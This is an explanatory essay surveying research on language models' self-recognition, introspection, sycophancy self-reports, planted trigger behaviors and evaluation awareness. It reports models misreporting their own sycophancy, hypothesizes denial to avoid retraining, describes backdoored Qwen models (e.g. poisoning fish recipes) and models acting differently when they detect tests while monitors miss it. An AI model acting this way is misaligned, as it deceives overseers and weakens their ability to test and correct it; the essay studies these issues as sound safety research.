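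There is no clear trend across model generations. GPT-4 recognized its own summaries better than GPT-3.5 did, but Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 did better and GPT-4 scored below 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized its own text better than Llama 3 8B did. The newest models in these tests date from August 2025, so later models could do better or worse.

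To separate these explanations, researchers could give each current model pairs of texts trimmed to equal length, one written by that model and one by another model of similar quality, and record both its answers and their probabilities. Each model should also act as an observer, trying to identify the other models' texts.

### Recognizing a text and recognizing a tendency

A model that recognized its own texts perfectly might still be unable to pick out a description of its behavior. A model can recognize its own writing by its style without being able to say what is distinctive about that style, much as people recognize a friend's handwriting without knowing how the friend forms each letter. A description written by someone else doesn't display the model's style. To recognize itself in the sentence "this assistant rarely asks clarifying questions", the model has to know roughly how often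 it asks them and how often other assistants do.

A model may also know one of its tendencies without recognizing its own texts. The models that researchers fine-tuned to prefer risky options could call themselves risk-seeking without seeing any of their earlier choices, but they might still have failed to tell their own essays from another model's.

Length may be a case where recognizing one's own text overlaps with recognizing descriptions of one's behavior. The assistant version of Llama 3 treated longer news summaries as its own, and the base version did the opposite. If the assistant version recognizes that it writes longer summaries than people do, it should also accept the description "this assistant's news summaries are longer than those people write" and reject the reverse. Researchers could test this with texts they already have, by measuring how a model's writing differs from others'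 and asking it to choose between descriptions of the differences. A model that picked the right texts but the wrong descriptions would be relying on features of its style that it can't describe.

Length and formatting are also the easiest tendencies to learn about because every response shows them, whereas a habit of giving in to users shows up only when a user disputes an answer.

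## What happens inside a model that recognizes its own text

Researchers have found two differences in how models internally process their own text and text by others. Large assistant models predict the next word more confidently when the text so far is their own, and some models can compare what they appear to have written with a record of what they were about to write. Both signals concern particular pieces of text, so a model couldn't use either to judge whether a description of its habits is true.

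### Entropy and surprise

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprise of the token that follows is

S = −ln p

where p is the probability the model had given that token. Entropy, H, is the surprise the model should expect on average, given its own probabilities:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms, the unit for both is the nat.

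Suppose that after "For breakfast I had", a model assigns a 25% probability to each of "toast", "eggs", "fruit" and "cereal". Its entropy is 1.39 nats, and its surprise is also 1.39 nats whichever of the four comes next. Suppose that after "For breakfast I had bacon and", it assigns 97% to "eggs" and 1% to each of the other three. Its entropy is then only 0.17 nats, and its surprise is 0.03 nats if "eggs" comes next and 4.6 nats if "fruit" does.

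### More certain about its own text

For *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey had five assistant models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and the researchers measured the entropy of its predictions as it read. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one set of answers had simply been easier to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that set.

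The effect depends on model size. Models with about 70 billion parameters had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers than on other models' answers, while models with about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no difference.

The effect also depends on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers compared versions of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of its training, each reading its own text and text from other models. The base version showed no difference between the two. After training on example responses, the model was more certain about its own text, but only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Training on preferences between responses extended the effect to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. The first two methods can use responses written by others, so a model apparently doesn't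 have to train on its own text to react to it differently.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but the model may not identify the text as its own. An assistant model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so few tokens are surprising when it reads its own answers. Unsurprising tokens make later predictions more certain, even in a base model. The researchers suggest that assistant training may start a feedback loop, in which a more confident model produces less surprising text, which makes it more confident still.

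They tested the effect of surprise by adding a single token to a fixed text and measuring the new entropy, H′. They used tokens ranging from very likely to unlikely. The change roughly followed

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β

where a and β are constants fitted to the data. A token that was more surprising than expected tended to raise the entropy, and a less surprising one tended to lower it. With ordinary web text, β was near zero, so a token exactly as surprising as expected (S = H) left the entropy about the same. In a chat, β was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even then. The researchers also found patterns of internal activity that tracked surprise. Pushing Llama 3.1 70B's activity toward the high-surprise patterns raised its entropy, and pushing it toward the low-surprise ones reduced it, so surprise does affect the model's certainty.

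Surprise may not fully explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the assistant's turns in Llama's conversations with turns by another model, Llama represented surprise and entropy along almost unrelated internal directions. But the other model was a much smaller Qwen, so Llama may have been reacting partly to the quality of the text.

### Which texts the Assistant claims

A model may be more certain about its own text without labeling that text as its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) looked for a connection between the two in Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged the summaries as each of those personas and as the ordinary Assistant, for a total of 23 judges. For each summary, it chose whether the author was "Me" or "Someone else". The claim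 rate is the average probability it gave to "Me".

| Text shown to the Assistant | Claim rate |
|---|---|
| Its own summaries | 0.85–0.88 |
| Summaries by the base version of Llama | Similar |
| Summaries by the librarian | 0.89 |
| Summaries by the pirate | 0.05 |
| Summaries by people | Near 0 |
| Famous texts, such as the Declaration of Independence | Near 0 |

The Assistant thus claimed the librarian's summaries as readily as its own. This was a mistake if "me" means the Assistant character. If "me" means the weights, which produced all the summaries, the Assistant was right to claim the librarian's but wrong to disown the pirate's. Its answers fit neither meaning exactly, and seem to depend on whether a text sounds like something the Assistant could have written.

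G. compared the claim rates with two other measurements. One was the distance between a persona's average internal activity and the Assistant's. The other was the entropy gap, which is the Assistant's entropy on a persona's summaries minus the persona's own entropy on them. This gap is large for distinctive personas because their writing is harder for the Assistant to predict than for the personas themselves. Across the 22 personas, the Assistant's claim rate correlated at −0.88 with distance and −0.81 with the entropy gap.

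Low entropy alone can't explain the Assistant's judgments, however. Llama predicts famous texts with very low entropy because it has memorized them, but it still classifies them as written by someone else.

### Comparing a text with the Assistant's style

The other personas' judgments were lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries as its own at a rate of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's at 0.30. For distinctive personas, the entropy gap between judge and author doesn't predict such judgments well. Comparing the judge's entropy with the Assistant's on the same text, whoever wrote it, works better.

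G. suggests that the model is doing something like a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable a text is under two hypotheses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pirate reads ten tokens by the dragon. As the pirate, the model gives each token a probability of 0.2, while as the Assistant it would give each 0.1. The ratio is

(0.2 / 0.1)¹⁰ = 1,024

so the text is about a thousand times more probable if the pirate wrote it than if the Assistant did, and the pirate claims it. The dragon might have given each token a probability of 0.4, which would make the dragon a thousand times more likely again as the author. But the pirate never considers the dragon. If the pirate read a librarian's summary and the two probabilities were reversed, the ratio would be about 1 to 1,000 and the pirate would disown it.

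This may be because a persona prompt works by shifting the model's activity away from the Assistant's. The Assistant would then always be available for comparison, whereas the pirate's prompt contains no information about how a dragon writes. This is speculation, and G. didn't test it directly.

Some evidence suggests that the Assistant has a special role. When G. replaced the Assistant in the comparison with each of the other personas, the Assistant was among the three best predictors for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. It ranked only between 15th and 22nd of 23 for judges that resemble it. The comparison is useless for the Assistant's own judgments, because the difference is always zero. A rule that chose between two predictors according to a judge's distance from the Assistant had moderate success, with a correlation of 0.47 with the claim rates of judges that were not used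 to fit it.

These main results are correlations from a single model. In a separate experiment, G. changed Llama's activity along a direction associated with entropy. A strong push toward low entropy made Llama label nearly every summary as its own, including those written by people, and a strong push the other way made it attribute nearly all of them to others. Like the direction Ackerman and Panickssery found in a smaller Llama, this one affects how often the model labels text as its own much more than how accurately it does so. The changes in activity worked mainly through the text before the summary. When G. changed only the activity on the summary, pushes in both directions made Llama attribute its own summaries to others.

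Llama is also good at recognizing famous human authors from short passages, and G. found that it seems to do this partly in the same layers and at the same points in the text as when it recognizes its own writing. It may therefore recognize its own text much as it recognizes Shakespeare's, as the work of an author whose style it knows.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer models might behave differently. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models and found that 44% had largely disappeared in current models. But models' tendency to favor their own work when grading had grown stronger, so there is no sign here that they have stopped reacting to their own text.

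### Noticing inserted words

A model can also judge whether it wrote something by checking what it had intended to write. Developers and users can prefill a reply by writing its first words and letting the model continue. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested how Claude models tell prefilled words from their own.

The experiment uses concept injection. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activity in another conversation makes the model represent bread, even if the text doesn't mention it.

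Lindsey first told the models that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failure, it denied noticing anything, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters" and corrected itself. Base models' rate of correct detections was no higher than their rate of false alarms.

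In the prefill experiment, a model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the reply with a random word unrelated to the sentence, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually answered that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it.

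Two controls make this result more convincing. Injecting the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. Neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled reply, so the model must have been using its activity from before the reply. The model could have consulted a stored intention. Or the injection could have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, leading the model to work out afresh that "bread" was a plausible answer. Lindsey allows for possibilities between these two. The effect was strongest in an earlier layer than the one that worked best for noticing injected thoughts, which suggests the two abilities have different mechanisms.

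G. and Lindsey found related evidence in Llama 3.1 70B without adding artificial patterns. They first showed that assistant models settle on a topic before they begin to write. When asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama chose among far fewer foods than its base version did. Prefilling an answer with the words "Haggis is" made its later predictions less certain than when the user had asked about haggis. The same happened in all eight subjects they tested, even though the prefilled words came from Llama's own earlier answers and so matched its style.

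They then told Llama there was a 50% chance that someone had prefilled its reply and, after it had answered, asked whether this had happened. Before Llama gave its verdict, they replaced the stored activity for the user's question with activity from a different question. For example, if they had asked Llama to think of a food and it had freely written about something other than haggis, they might insert the activity from a question about haggis. For all eight subjects, Llama then wrongly concluded, in at least one version of the experiment, that its answer had been prefilled. In the reverse test, they prefilled answers and then inserted the activity from a question that matched them. Llama's probability of reporting a prefill, initially between 0.56 and 0.99, fell to below 0.01 for four of five subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth.

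The answer was the same before and after the replacement, so Llama must have been comparing it with what it had stored about the question. The surprise signal played no part in this. When G. and Lindsey inserted only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same, while inserting the rest reproduced the whole effect. This could explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that predictability had little to do with which texts Llama 3 8B claimed as its own. Even if a model predicts its own text with more certainty, its answer about authorship need not depend on that certainty.

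A model's stated reasons may not accurately describe how it reached its verdict. In one example, Llama correctly reported a prefill in its answer about a color and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The prompt had told it to look for changes of style. If the verdict comes mainly from a stored intention, this explanation misses the main cause, as did the reasons shoppers gave for choosing among identical stockings.

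### A year of replications

Other researchers have spent a year trying to reproduce and explain the concept-injection results. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were messy, and Shiller concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. For example, an injection could make a model less sure of all its answers, and so more likely to say yes to any question it would normally answer with a firm no. Lindsey had checked for this with unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers, but the underlying probabilities could shift without changing the final answer.

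A model's denials can also be unreliable, because it may deny having thoughts on the grounds that it is an AI. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, while its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting one. These signs faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also reports that models detected injections, without false alarms, and did so best as an assistant persona.

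Shiller leaves the question open. Outsiders can't alter the internal activity of the most promising models, so researchers at the companies that own them would have to show that these models differ from the open ones. For now, concept injection is weak evidence that models can introspect in general, and Singh and colleagues' objection that a model may notice a disturbance without knowing its cause still applies. The prefill results are harder to dismiss because they depend on which concept Lindsey injected and when, but they show at most that a model can check one reply against one earlier intention.

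### Why this doesn't help with descriptions

Suppose a model reads the sentence "this assistant rarely asks clarifying questions", which someone else wrote. The probability it assigns to the word "rarely" depends largely on how people write about assistants. A model that asks such questions all the time could predict the sentence just as easily, so a high probability is no evidence that a description is true of the model reading it.

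This would be true even if the model had written the description itself. Low surprise might then help it recognize its own wording, but models often describe themselves wrongly, and a false self-description would be as familiar as a true one. In Song and colleagues' test of four open-weight models, the descriptions the models rated most probable predicted their behavior poorly.

To help a model recognize descriptions of its own behavior, an internal signal would have to vary with how often the model behaves as described and affect its answer when it reads the description. The signal should also be specific to the model, so that the same sentence about a different assistant doesn't produce the same response. The closest example so far is the single vector that made models both choose risky options and call themselves risk-seeking, but researchers had introduced that tendency. No one seems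 to have found such a signal for a tendency acquired in ordinary training.

Stored intentions could help in some cases. A model could imagine a user making an impossible hotel request and check how it intends to reply. If it nearly always handles such requests the same way, one imagined case might be enough to pick the right description. For habits that vary from task to task, it would still have to imagine many cases.

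Newer tools could make it easier to look for a more direct signal of self-recognition. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Researchers could apply the method to a model as it reads descriptions of its own habits and those of other models.

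Researchers would still have to show that any signal they found affects the model's choice of description. One way would be to train two copies of a model to have different habits and give both the same descriptions. They could then test whether moving the signal from one copy to the other changes which description the second copy chooses.

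## What the results mean for honesty and for reasoning about one's situation

Suppose a model reads "this assistant often abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees" and replies that the description doesn't fit it, but researchers have found that it gives in a third of the time. The reply is wrong, but it is a lie only if the model has information that contradicts the reply. Most of the experiments so far measure accuracy, so they don't show whether models are being honest.

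It is hard to say when a model knows something about itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a standard from research on models that keep secrets. Under this standard, a model knows what it is hiding if it sometimes reports it, even though it usually censors it. For sycophancy, the admissions should also be accurate, because a model that confesses to everything under pressure hasn't revealed any knowledge.

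### Four causes of a false denial

The model may lack information about how often it gives in. If so, rewording the question shouldn't make its estimates match its behavior, but evidence about its past behavior should improve them. Blandfort and Pawar's results on sycophancy mostly fit this explanation. Anonymity and third-person wording didn't weaken the models' denials, and informal wording and slang didn't help Llama 3.3 70B predict where it gave in more. But when models were given records of their behavior in other subjects, the average correlation between predictions and behavior rose from 0.03 to 0.38.

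Some models seem to have relevant information. Blandfort and Pawar also tried randomized response, a survey method that uses chance to make any single admission deniable. For one model, this produced a correlation of 0.47, after they used separate data to decide which way to read its answers. The correlation came from how often the model chose the evasive option, so the model never actually reported the behavior. The models whose self-ratings on sycophancy were inversely related to their behavior also seem to have had some information, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

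A second possible cause is a flattering default, where the model describes itself as it would describe any good assistant. Researchers could test for this by describing the same behavior favorably, as in "this assistant is willing to reconsider when users object". A model with a flattering default should accept this version and reject the original, although both are true of it. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-reports underestimated their sycophancy by about as much as other models' self-reports would have if used in their place, which suggests a shared default. Ignorance and a flattering default can easily occur together, because a model that lacks information about its own habits still has to give an answer.

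Training may also have taught the model to deny bad behavior. Developers teach models to refuse certain things, and a model could learn "I would not" as a response to any question that mentions them. Such a denial should depend on how the question is worded, and it should be weaker in versions of the model from before that training. The best evidence comes from questions about forbidden tools. Five of six models predicted that they would never use them, even after the researchers explained in full how the pressure to do so would build up. These models gave the same flat denial about other models by name, so a bias in their own favor doesn't fully explain it. Answers about AI agents in general varied more.

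*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for implicit bias, where models' stated intentions correlated negatively with their behavior (−0.59). The paper's explanation is that safety training changed what the models endorse but not their underlying associations. The correlation between self-reports and behavior was weakly positive for sycophancy (0.19) and much stronger for honesty (0.67).

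Finally, the model may know that it gives in but deny it to get a better outcome. Its denials should then depend on what it expects to happen if it admits the behavior. For example, it might deny being sycophantic when told that sycophantic models will be retrained, but admit it when its answer has no consequences. It should also use this knowledge when doing so helps, perhaps by asking another model to check its work after a user objects, which a model without the knowledge couldn't do. Researchers should run these tests in separate conversations, because *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that answering a questionnaire can itself change a model's later behavior.

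A model that lied consistently in all of these tests would be hard to catch. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a consistent misreport can produce the same transcript as a sincere mistake, and their own experiments with incentives couldn't fully separate the two. They suggest training a classifier on a model's internal activity. This could provide evidence that the model wasn't simply ignorant, but it couldn't prove that the model was lying, because the model might contain the information without being able to use it in its answer.

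I think the best explanation of the sycophancy results for ordinary models is that they don't know how often they give in and assume a flattering answer by default. Learned denial probably contributes when the behavior is clearly forbidden. None of these experiments gives evidence of strategic lying. Still, a model that predicts 0% without knowing its own rate is claiming more certainty than it has. It would be more honest to say that it doesn't know how often it gives in, but that AI assistants often do.

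### Training a model to reveal a hidden behavior

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to get models to report behaviors they don't normally mention. They used eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 14B. Seven had a planted behavior, usually one that appeared only under certain conditions, such as switching to French after a special string of characters or adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. The eighth had no planted behavior and served as a control.

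The method is "task-specific" because each model gets its own reporting adapter. The models did not have to predict what they would do in particular tasks. The procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the end of up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and an equal number of ordinary prompts. The average difference gave a direction, v, that represents the planted behavior.
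2. They trained the adapter on 37 general prompts, such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" Training pushed the model's activity, h, toward v by means of the penalty max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)), which disappears once the two are similar enough. Another penalty kept the model describing the behavior in plain English, since it might otherwise just start answering in French.
3. They asked the model 100 general questions about itself, five times each. Another model judged whether each answer described the planted behavior, and a question counted as a success if at least one of its five answers did.

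The new method's average success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for Introspection Adapters, the earlier method that uses a single adapter for many models. The earlier method scored 1.00 on some behaviors, such as inserting French phrases into English answers, and 0.00 on others, such as switching to French entirely. The new method scored above 0.10 in all eight cases.

These rates are higher than the share of correct answers. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being right, the success rate would be

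1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Wrong answers were also common. With the new adapters, 29% of all answers confidently described some other unusual behavior, compared with 59% for the earlier method. Even correct reports often included an invented trigger, such as a claim that the model switches to French when the user greets it in Spanish. An auditor would have to test whether the model behaves as each report describes.

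Some reports went beyond the training examples. One model had learned only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, but with its adapter it said, "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true." It did give false answers more broadly under certain prompts. The automated judge counted 420 of this model's 500 answers as general descriptions of this kind. The true number is probably much lower, because human raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classified as general.

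The reports also seem to depend on what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five versions of the French-switching model, saved at different points during fine-tuning. The success rate was at most 0.08 for the versions that had barely learned the behavior, and above 0.50 for those that had mostly or fully learned it. An adapter that only repeated the content of the training data should have worked about equally well for all five.

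But the model's report depends heavily on the adapter, which pushes the model's activity toward a pattern that the researchers extracted, much as a concept injection does. The model then describes that pattern. Without an adapter, the three models whose false or harmful behavior had spread beyond their training examples never reported it correctly. This failure isn't evidence of lying, because the method doesn't assume that a model already knows about its behavior. If an adapter made a sycophantic model stop denying its sycophancy, we would learn that the model's activity contained relevant information, but not whether the model could have used that information before.

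The method also needs examples of the behavior, which come from the fine-tuning data. No such dataset exists for the ordinary sycophancy of a released model. Researchers could try comparing conversations where the model gives in to the user with ones where it doesn't, but the resulting direction might represent something other than sycophancy, such as how confident the user sounds.

### When a model thinks something is its own

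A model may also give a false but sincere answer because it is mistaken about which model it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* studied how models' beliefs about their identity affect their judgments. GPT-4o paired good and bad words with the names GPT and Gemini. In the ChatGPT app, 98.4% of its pairings favored GPT. Through OpenAI's developer interface, where the model had no system prompt telling it its name, only 52.7% did, which is about chance.

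The researchers then added a statement of identity to the developer version's prompt. When the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, 94.3% of its pairings favored GPT, compared with only 0.2% when the prompt falsely identified it as Gemini. Models even came to favor Kingo, a fictional model, after being told they were Kingo. The effect was weaker in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no clear preference between GPT and Gemini when told it was ChatGPT.

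An assigned identity also changed practical advice. GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale:

| Identity given to GPT-4o | Rating if the chatbot used GPT | Rating if it used Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

Similar experiments covered security software and a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another. Across all the experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini significantly favored the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

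Telling the models "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning the name isn't enough to explain the effect. The researchers also argue that the models weren't just playing a role, since telling them to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. This evidence is weaker, because a model could be playing the role of ChatGPT and also be bad at following an instruction to be neutral. Whether or not the models were playing a role, the assigned name changed their judgments even though it gave them no information about their own behavior.

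Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied the effect of telling models that they were playing a game against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. A player who contributes C points, when the two contribute T in total, ends the round with

(10 − C) + 1.6T / 2

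A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point they contribute, so a selfish player should keep everything. But if both players contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

The researchers told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that their opponent was a model with their own name. In the first two studies, the second claim was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The table shows how the average contribution changed when the prompt gave the model's own name in games where both players had the same goal.

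| Model | Common good, first wording | Own score, first wording | Common good, second wording | Own score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

With the first wording, models pursuing the common good contributed less when told they were playing themselves, and models pursuing their own score contributed more. With the second wording, most of the effect disappeared and some of it reversed. The second study also stopped reminding the models in every round who they were playing, and stopped asking for their reasoning, so the wording alone may not explain the difference.

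In a third study, four copies of the same model actually played together. When told this, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if its goal was the common good, the opposite of its behavior in the first study. Only some of the differences in each study were statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether the models recognized that they were playing against themselves. The prompts in the first two studies identified the opponent only by a name, such as GPT-4o, and GPT-4o often doesn't identify itself correctly unless it has been told its name. There was also no condition that named a different model, so any named opponent might have had a similar effect. The results show that telling a model who its opponent is can change its behavior, but they don't show that it cooperates more with itself.

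Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation.

Some newer models seem to show little bias when they are simply told that a text is theirs. Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts more favorably when told that Claude had written them, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the ratings differed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

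This doesn't test self-recognition, because the model is told who wrote the transcript. Another Anthropic system card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Developers could turn such a review into a recognition test by removing the names from assessments of several models and asking each model which assessment describes its own behavior.

### Drawing conclusions about one's situation

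A model that recognizes itself in a description might learn something about its situation as well as its habits. Suppose its training data include the sentence "model X gives longer answers when researchers test it". To make use of this, the model would have to do three things:

1. Recall the sentence when it becomes relevant.
2. Work out that it is model X.
3. Combine this with what it can see in the conversation and draw a conclusion, for example that its unusually long answers suggest it is being tested.

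Experiments on out-of-context reasoning provide good evidence for the first step. The second step is harder because many models can't correctly identify their own version.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can apply such a description to itself. The researchers trained a Qwen model on invented documents about a fictional family of models that add a special marker to their answers when they believe someone is testing them. The trained model then used the marker itself, mostly on exam-style questions, even when its prompt didn't say it belonged to the family. But the researchers had also trained it on example answers with the marker, so it is unclear how much of the behavior came from identifying with the models in the documents.

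As for the third step, models can often tell when they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests much more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards, but mentioned them less often without being asked. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's similar conclusion that the model can often distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. These results don't show that the models used descriptions of themselves, because they may have recognized the tests from features of the tests alone. None of these studies follows an ordinary model through all three steps.

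If models could reliably recognize descriptions of their own behavior, they could give useful warnings. A model that recognized that its version often drops a condition from an impossible request could tell the user or check its answer again. It could also tell its developer when a published description no longer seems to fit.

A model that works out what its examiners are looking for could behave differently while they watch, which would make good test results weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. This is already a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Developers can't yet rely on internal measurements to detect this awareness when a model doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues tried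 three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, and none reliably showed when their model would use its marker.

Poor self-recognition offers little protection against this problem. A model that fails to pick out its own description could still anticipate how researchers will test it. It doesn't need to identify which model it is if it can identify itself as an AI assistant and has learned how researchers usually test AI assistants. If the test is easy to spot, it may not need any text about AI models at all.

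This also means developers can get some of the benefits without waiting for models to recognize themselves. They could put the model's exact version and a summary of its measured habits in the system prompt, so that the model can warn users about those habits. This would make the second step trivial, but would probably add little to the risk if the summary covered everyday habits and left out how the developer tests for them.
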